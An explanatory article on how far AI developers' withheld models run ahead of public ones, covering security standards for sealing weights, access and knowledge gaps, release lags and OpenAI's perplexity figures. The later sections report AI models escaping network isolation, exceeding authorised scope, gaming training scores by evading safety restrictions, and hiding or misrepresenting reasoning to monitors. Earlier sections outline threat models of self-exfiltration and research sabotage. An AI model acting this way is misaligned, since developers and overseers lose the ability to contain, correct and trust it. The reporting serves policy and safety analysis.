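# Hidden gaps between withheld and public AI models

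## Why a developer might withhold its strongest model

When a company trains an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, its staff first test it, refine it and use it for their own research. Customers get access later, if at all. Delaney and Maheshwari (2026) say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this internal period lasts weeks or months for the most advanced models. During that time, the most capable model in existence may be unavailable to the public.

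A *withheld model* is a trained model that its developer uses or stores but does not offer to the general public. A *public model* is one that anyone can use by paying for access or downloading it. Developers offer some models only to a few chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These models also count as withheld.

Security is one of the more serious reasons to withhold a model. A strong model is expensive to build and may be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a developer may keep it private and sell only weaker ones. Scientists, legislators and the public then base their view of AI on the weaker models.

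### Basic terms

An AI model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's consent. A thief can also undo the developer's precautions. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in a 2024 talk that his group had spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta offers for download.

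Developers set a model's weights in stages. In *pretraining*, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights step by step so that it better predicts the next piece of text. *Later training*, also called post-training or fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering.

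*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that major AI companies routinely distill their own best models because the smaller "student" costs less to run than its "teacher". Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. A *derivative* is any weaker or smaller model that a developer makes from a stronger one, by distillation or other means.

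*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for models that do privileged work such as AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the company's own computing systems.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers report the results in a *system card*, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. They usually publish a system card when they release a model, and there is no standard procedure for reporting publicly on models they don't release.

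### The sealed-model proposal

A developer can guard against theft by keeping its strongest model in a heavily guarded computing environment and serving the public only smaller derivatives. Every computer that answers customers' requests needs the weights of the model it runs, and a popular service needs many such computers, all reachable in some way from the internet. If they hold only a derivative, a thief who breaks into them does not get the strongest model.

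The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a guarded environment at Security Level 5, the top of a five-level scale that RAND introduced in 2024. The scale starts at Level 1, which keeps out amateurs. Level 5 should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, which the draft likens to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

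The design stores the protected models in isolated groups of computers called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only tested, cryptographically signed software. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. A wider research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world (an "air gap"). Staff and AI systems can use it to run experiments that do not touch the weights directly.

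The design also assumes that some intruders will get in unnoticed, so hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave. For example, a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would fill two terabytes and take about 23 days to leave through an outlet of one megabyte per second. A written answer of several pages would take a fraction of a second. The method works only while the model is far larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

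Serving customers from such an environment would be difficult. The draft allows no publicly accessible components on the protected network, and a talk from the year before, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), listed as an open question whether a model could still answer requests at all under Level 5. A company could get around this by selling access to derivatives while keeping its strongest model inside. The lost income may also matter less than it seems. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own research, and they expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from serving it to customers.

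How much protection a developer gets from releasing a weaker derivative depends on how it weakens the model. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) describes Anthropic's public model Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. In June 2026, the US government temporarily placed export controls on both models after a demonstration that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. If a developer only adds safeguards to a strong model, the public-facing computers still hold that model's weights, and a thief who copies them gets its full capabilities. A thief who copies a student model gets less, because the weights themselves are less capable.

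However, distillation also makes some of the withheld model's ability public. The draft standard lists a protected model's outputs among the assets to guard, because an adversary could use them to train a copy. A developer that distils a public model from a protected one does much the same thing on purpose, and the better the public model is, the more of the protected model's ability becomes public.

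In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The task force behind the draft standard hopes to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo also proposed smaller pilot sites that could double as "emergency" facilities for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Such models complicate any plan to seal the strongest model, because a developer may not know beforehand which one will need it.

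### Other reasons for holding a model back

Fear of theft is rarely a developer's only reason to withhold a model. The developer may also fear misuse by customers, and so give a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders first, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Staff may still be training the model to refuse harmful requests, which takes weeks. Engineers may also need time to build the infrastructure that makes a large model cheap enough to offer widely. And a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product that competitors can buy.

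These motives imply different lengths of delay. Safety work and engineering eventually end, at least in principle, but the commercial motive grows stronger as models get better at research. Outsiders see only that the developer has not released a model, and usually cannot tell why.

A withheld model need not be a new generation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, lists several kinds of model that developers may never intend to release. These include "helpful-only" versions without built-in refusals, which staff use in safety tests, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Such a model may be more dangerous than the public version if stolen, even if it is no more capable.

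### Danger before release

In the early 2020s, AI safety policy focused on having developers and outside testers examine a model before its public release. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, challenged this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR accepts that testing before release is useful, but argues that it suits products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it.

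METR described three ways harm could occur before a model is released. Someone may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Testing the model just before release would be too late to prevent any of these.

According to METR, a company can end customer misuse by taking a model offline and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist. On this view, withholding a model removes only part of the danger, and a stored model is safe only if its storage is secure.

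Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies might come to keep their most advanced systems internal for as long as those systems are in use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour such a company employs. If a model can do their work, the company gains more by running many copies of it than by selling access. And if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, each company has reason to keep both the model and any news of it from its rivals.

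Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for this forecast was thin. They could point to GPT-4, which OpenAI had in house for six months before release, and to a few similar cases. These cases show that companies delay releases, but not that they will stop releasing models. In mid-2026 the leading companies were still selling access to very strong models. The America First Policy Institute reported that selected partners had started to receive models before the public, and thought this was probably widening the gap between internal and public capabilities.

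Stix and colleagues also explained why long internal use could itself be dangerous. A company has less incentive to put safeguards on a model that only its staff will use, and the model may have access to code, computing power and the training of its successors. They focused on two outcomes. In one, a model that secretly pursues its own aims helps build the next generation of models, and the developer loses control. In the other, a company gains so much from automated research that it accumulates power that democratic institutions neither see nor check.

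In August 2025, the policy researchers Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that American companies' unreleased models are both the country's greatest technological advantage and a serious national security vulnerability. A foreign state that steals a public model is still behind, because the developer has a better one internally. To catch up, it has to steal the internal model. Delaney and Acharya argued that companies underinvest in protecting these models because strong security is expensive and slows research, and because competitors get part of the benefit.

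They also saw a use for the delay. The months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. This works only if someone outside the company knows about the model and can use it, which complete secrecy would prevent.

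All three works ask for more disclosure, but to different people. METR holds that the public has a right to know what risks developers impose on it and how they manage them, and that independent experts should examine the measures. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency", in which developers write a system card before internal deployment begins and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require information about the most capable internal systems, while rivals, hackers and foreign adversaries learn as little as possible. They disagree largely about whether too little disclosure endangers the public more than too much endangers the developer.

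Even METR, which goes furthest towards openness, grants that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret adds some security. But a developer can guard the weights without concealing the model. The air gap and the limits on outgoing data work just as well when the model is publicly known, although publicity might draw more determined attackers. The remaining questions are how much protection secrecy adds to these safeguards, who bears the burden of it, and whether a developer can gain that protection without imposing the burden.

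## Two different gaps: what outsiders can use and what they know

When a developer withholds its best model, outsiders cannot use it, and they may not know how good it is. These are separate problems, though people often treat them as one, because a company can publish detailed test results for a model that no customer may use. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant linked the two problems, calling internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

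### Definitions

Suppose that a single number could express how capable a model is. Three quantities then describe the situation on any given date:

- *I* is the capability of the best model that exists, including models inside companies.
- *P* is the capability of the best public model.
- *E* is outsiders' estimate of *I*.

The *access gap* is *I* − *P*, the difference in capability between the best model and the best one the public can use. The *knowledge gap* is *I* − *E*, the difference between the best model's real capability and what outsiders believe it to be. Both terms are this reference's own.

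The knowledge gap can be negative, if outsiders believe in a stronger model than anyone has, but the access gap cannot, because a developer can always use the models it offers to others. Outsiders who assume that the best public model is the best there is set *E* equal to *P*, so their knowledge gap equals the access gap. If outsiders instead estimate hidden progress correctly, their knowledge gap is zero, although they still cannot use the withheld model.

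The table shows how the two gaps vary independently. The numbers are invented.

| | Outsiders' estimate is right | Outsiders' estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use the best model | Released: *I* = 160, *P* = 160, *E* = 160. Both gaps are 0. | Rumoured but not real: *I* = 160, *P* = 160, *E* = 170. The access gap is 0 and the knowledge gap is −10. |
| The public cannot use the best model | Sealed but documented: *I* = 170, *P* = 160, *E* = 170. The access gap is 10 and the knowledge gap is 0. | Sealed and undisclosed: *I* = 170, *P* = 160, *E* = 160. Both gaps are 10. |

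Claude Mythos Preview was close to "sealed but documented" in April 2026. As *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes, Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results and a large advance in hacking ability before any general release. GPT-4 was closer to "sealed and undisclosed" in late 2022, when OpenAI had the model but had not announced it.

In practice, releasing a model does not fully close the knowledge gap, because even a public model can be hard to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. It often makes sense to state the gaps separately for each field, because a company's internal model might match its public one at writing but far surpass it at hacking.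 *E* is also a guess with a margin of error, and it varies among outsiders.

Published documents can also leave a knowledge gap. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. METR read a private version. According to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions concerned the same models, and the difference in wording affected how fast readers thought the company was moving, but not their access to the models. Outsiders need a figure for the pace of progress to estimate how good the company's unreleased models are.

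### What a developer can hide

A developer can hide four things about a model: that it exists, how capable it is, how staff made it, and what they use it for. Only capability counts directly toward the knowledge gap, but outsiders can use the other three as evidence of it.

A developer may disclose some of these facts and keep others secret. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had shown it internal data. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the public learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic chose and that differ from the ones its staff use. METR also published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models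 were improving.

The public did not learn how Anthropic had achieved this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

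This reasoning applies much more strongly to methods than to scores, because a rival who learns the training method may be able to reproduce a result, while one who learns only the benchmark score knows just that the result is possible. Disclosing that a model exists falls somewhere in between, since it can alert competitors to a new training run long before release, a drawback that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges.

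The uses of a model affect its risks, and Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently infer its uses or its risks from public evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use is "upstream" of public products, because a company's decision to use its best model to speed up research helps determine which models the public gets later, and when. A company that hides how it uses a model therefore also hides something about its future products.

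The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, particularly those used only inside companies. It acknowledges that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

### Lag and distance

People can express the access gap as a difference in capability or as a lag in time. The lag is the time since a developer first had a model as good as today's best public one. Two companies with the same lag can have very different leads in capability over the best public model, depending on how fast their own models are improving.

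The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so distance can be measured in ECI points. If the best score rises at a steady rate, the distance equals that rate multiplied by the lag. At about 15 points a year, a six-month lag is a distance of 7.5 points. If the rate doubles to 30 points a year, the public is 15 points behind, even though the developer still holds its models back for six months.

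The lag can also shrink while the distance stays the same. At the doubled speed, if a company cut its lag from six months to three, the distance would stay at 7.5 points. The company could truthfully say it was releasing models much sooner, but the public would be no closer to its best model.

A doubling of the growth rate is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. METR found a further acceleration at Anthropic, estimating from the company's own version of the index that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a six-month lag would now equal about 14 points, with an interval of about 11 to 21.

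Acceleration can also create a knowledge gap, even for outsiders who know the exact lag. Suppose the best public model scores 160 and everyone knows the best internal model is six months ahead. Outsiders who assume the old rate of 15 points a year estimate that the internal model scores 167.5. If the company's models have been improving by 30 points a year, the internal model scores 175, and outsiders underestimate it by 7.5 points.

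Outsiders usually estimate the rate of progress from public models. In the default method that Epoch AI describes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, each point on the trend line is a model that beat all previous releases, plotted at its release date. Staff may have been using the model for months by then. A constant lag moves the whole line later without changing its slope, but a growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. If a developer improves by 15 points a year while its lag grows by three months over that year, the public sees only nine months' worth of improvement, or 11.25 points.

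This effect may already matter a little at Anthropic. The company's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the additional models are decisive, because with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. However, the difference between the two figures is small compared with METR's margin of error, and the lower one already indicated a marked acceleration.

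These calculations also assume steady rates, so they miss sudden jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an essay on Mythos Preview, reads scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off a graph that Anthropic published. The two announcements were two months apart, but a gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a customer with access only to Opus 4.6 therefore had a model about 8 points below the company's best. Two months at the old rate would have produced a gap of less than 3 points. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic uses its own version of the index, so both scores in a comparison need to come from the same version.

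It is also unclear what 8 points mean in practice. The essay extrapolates from Opus 4.6 to a *time horizon* of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The two figures do not flatly contradict each other, because METR's tests were near the limit of what they could measure. But even with access to the model, METR could not estimate its time horizon to within a factor of six.

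### Hard cases

It is not always clear which model counts as the best that exists, or who counts as an outsider.

The first difficulty is how to count a model that is still in training. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, and staff can run these saved copies long before the final version is ready. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. It therefore makes sense to include in *I* the strongest saved copy that staff can already run, but not the finished model they hope to have in three months. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Model 4 finished training in September or October, so the company's best capability probably rose while METR was measuring it. METR also saw forecasts for a future model, which were evidence of the likely size of *I* at a later date, not its size when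 METR read them.

This choice has some legal importance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns of a blurred boundary between research, which the rules exempt, and deployment, which they regulate. A company could call a model a research project while its staff relied on it every day, so whether staff can use the model is a better test than the company's description.

A developer may also run the *public model's own weights without safeguards*, so that staff get answers to questions the public version refuses. Since *P* measures what outsiders can get a model to do, this creates an access gap in restricted subjects such as hacking and biology, and practically none elsewhere. Anyone who finds a way around the refusals narrows the gap without the developer releasing anything. If the weights are downloadable, users can close the gap by removing the safeguards themselves, as Palisade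 Research did with Llama 2.

Computing power raises a similar problem, because a model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computing on each question, for example by working for longer or trying many solutions. Thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, another commentator, as saying that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is informal and comes without a calculation, but the general point is sound. Even with the same public model, the gap may be considerable if each side uses as much computing as it can, though there is no gap if both use the same amount per question.

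The most consistent rule is to measure *P* with as much computing power as a customer can buy. If customers can buy everything the developer's staff use, the obstacle is price. An access gap remains only if the developer limits usage or reserves a more intensive mode for itself. Outsiders who spend little on testing a model may still have a large knowledge gap, because they have not seen what it does with more computing power.

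Some models go to a few partners, as Mythos Preview did. Definitions of internal deployment disagree about this case. For Stix and colleagues, the term means that only the developing organisation can use a system, so a model stops being purely internal when the first partner receives it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* defines the term to include models that are also available outside the company. Giving partners a model does not change the access gap as defined here, because *P* counts only models that anyone can use. Partners have their own gap, which may be zero. A hospital or software firm that is not a partner is no better off, unless the partners use the model on its behalf or publish what they find.

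Separating the two gaps also helps when a regulator or evaluator has seen a model that the public has not. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Its estimate of *I* could therefore be much better than the public's. How much the public gains depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish and whether people believe it.

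In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anyone can read these conclusions, but only METR and Anthropic can compare them with the private data. How much readers can revise their estimates of the risk therefore depends on how much they trust METR. If a regulator keeps its findings confidential, the public's estimate does not change.

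## How far internal models have run ahead of public ones

Developers seldom publish the capabilities of a model they are withholding, but they publish release dates, and some later say when training ended. These dates give the model's *release lag*, the time from when staff can first use it to when the public gets it or something comparable.

### Releases before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The public waited about nine months for the full model, but OpenAI had published its test scores and writing samples at the start, so the knowledge gap was small.

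Outsiders had much less information about GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with the older GPT-3.5, so millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing search in February 2023 but confirmed this only in March, so for about five weeks some people were using the best model without knowing it.

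OpenAI's next well-known case concerned mathematics. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Staff said they did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. The Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap in November 2025, when it released a downloadable mathematics model and reported a gold-medal score on the same problems, although these had been public for months by then.

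### Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it for general sale, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair flaws in important software first. It also published a system card with benchmark scores, results of hacking tests and examples of misbehaviour during testing.

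Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, cites an October post by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On this account, the model was unavailable and officially unannounced for about two months, apart from a leak in late March. It was then documented but still unavailable for about another two months.

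The public model Fable 5 only partly ended the wait in June, because it had reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. The four-month lag therefore applies to ordinary work such as writing and general programming, while the gap in the restricted fields remained. Tech Trenches dates the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, so Anthropic was still using both names five months later.

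Rivals can also shorten the public's wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026) puts that 16 days after Mythos Preview and about six weeks after GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in some field, the public waited much less than four months in that field.

The lags that outsiders could see at OpenAI in mid-2026 were still short. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced access to the company's new flagship for a limited group and promised general availability "in the coming weeks". OpenAI was using its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, internally by 1 August. On that date, according to *GPT 6*, a web page that collects reports about the model, OpenAI credited new mathematical results to an internal version. It began releasing the model to customers in early September.

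Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, thought even this short period had been valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He also said his team had moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux wrote this just as OpenAI started selling the model, so his praise also served to advertise it.

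In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation.

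GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but the cheaper Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol. This fits the report that GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model.

The table lists these cases alongside the oldest of the three recent unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic. That model finished training in July, according to The Indian Express.

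| Model | Inside the company by | Public by | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Known, counted from the announcement |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | Known, from OpenAI's own dates |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | November 2025, through DeepSeek's model | 4 months | Inferred from two companies' claims |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | June 2026, through Fable 5 | 4 months, longer in restricted fields | Reported, from Amodei's account |
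| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 1 month | Reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | About 2 months to the successor | Inferred from a press report and OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months | Reported, from METR |

These lags are not strictly comparable. GPT-4's lag starts at the end of training, while the lags for GPT-2 and Astra start when OpenAI first mentioned each model in public, after staff had already been using it. Model 2 was still unreleased when METR published, so its final lag is longer than the table shows, and an average over all the rows would be too low. The list also leaves out undisclosed models. METR learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that was still unreleased four years later.

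### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Release dates show how long the public waited, but not how much better the withheld model was. In a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI published a rare measurement of released and unreleased models on one scale. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November 2026.

The measure shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, computes −log *p*, and averages this over the text. This average is the *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability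 of 1 would score zero.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, a log-perplexity of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's test text is computer code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that staff keep out of the training data. The post gives these values:

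| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown new capabilities |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after staff switched to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects another such change between 0.68 and 0.70, about as far below 0.76 as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. The company attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated research.

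Pachocki names four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable but does not lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is never fully predictable, so improvements will look smaller as models approach the floor, even if each one brings a larger gain in ability.

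The third weakness matters most for estimating the gap. Thezvi went through the chart model by model and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Public models improved enormously between the two, and he attributes nearly all of that improvement to later training and the move to reasoning models. A company could therefore have a private model that is much more capable than its public one even if both had the same perplexity.

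Outsiders also raised doubts about the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI replaced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the uncertainty, and a model that scored 0.91 would score about 0.96 without being any worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides some real progress. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 if the later models all use the new tokenizer.

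The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is due to how it was measured. Thezvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. The mathematical breakthroughs came when perplexity fell, but OpenAI was improving many other things at the same time, so the lower perplexity may not have caused them.

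Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, provided a partial check by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test text and splits it into tokens in the same way. Most developers don't have that text or split text the same way, and Suleyman suggested that they might report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how the text is split.

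Thezvi reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model, and its next internal model, but neither he nor the text of OpenAI's post gives the gap's size. GPT-6.2 presumably predicts text at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did, which puts it at about 0.82 or lower. Pachocki describes the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as still to come, so the internal model was probably above 0.70. These figures give a rough upper limit of 0.12 for the gap, which may have been much smaller.

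For comparison, in December 2022 the public had GPT-3.5, which scored 0.99, while OpenAI already had GPT-4, which scored 0.91, a difference of 0.08. The perplexity figures therefore don't show whether the gap in late 2026 was larger or smaller than the one four years earlier. Even an equal difference could mean more today, because the same reduction may be worth more as scores approach the floor.

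### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, employees described the gap more dramatically. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely.

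According to these sources, the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some found ways around safety restrictions when doing so raised their training scores. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

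Mills did not name the sources or give any measurements of the gap. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or a difference in kind. Employees who want stricter safety rules or who own shares have a reason to stress how strong the models are. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and unwire.hk repeated the account without adding independent evidence, so their coverage does not make it more certain.

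Some of this has outside support. Mills points to mathematical proofs produced with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which show that at least some of these models can do exceptional work. In response, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the gap is large or says how large it is.

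### Whether the gap has widened

The gap in capability has probably widened since 2024, because models now improve more in each month before release. This is despite the public having waited longer for GPT-2 and GPT-4 than for Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. Her statement was as hard to check as recent claims of the opposite. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months later, so a substantial advance may already have been under way when she spoke. According to Natural 20, Pachocki said in April 2026 that progress over the previous two years had been "surprisingly slow", which also fits a modest gap in that period.

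METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is now 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, so a four-month lag now covers about as much progress as seven and a half months did then. By that measure, Mythos Preview's lag covered about as much progress as GPT-4's would have at the old rate, even though the public waited only a little over half as long. This does not prove that the gap is wider than in the winter of 2022–23, when the public had GPT-3.5 and OpenAI had GPT-4, which was a large difference. The gap seems to have shrunk after GPT-4's release and grown again in 2026.

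The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to keep growing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the wait before release will also get longer. To release a model, a company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and train the model in skills its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model. Releases may also provoke the public and governments if each new model threatens more jobs. These drawbacks, together with the commercial motive that Stix and colleagues described, leave the leading company little reason to release its best model.

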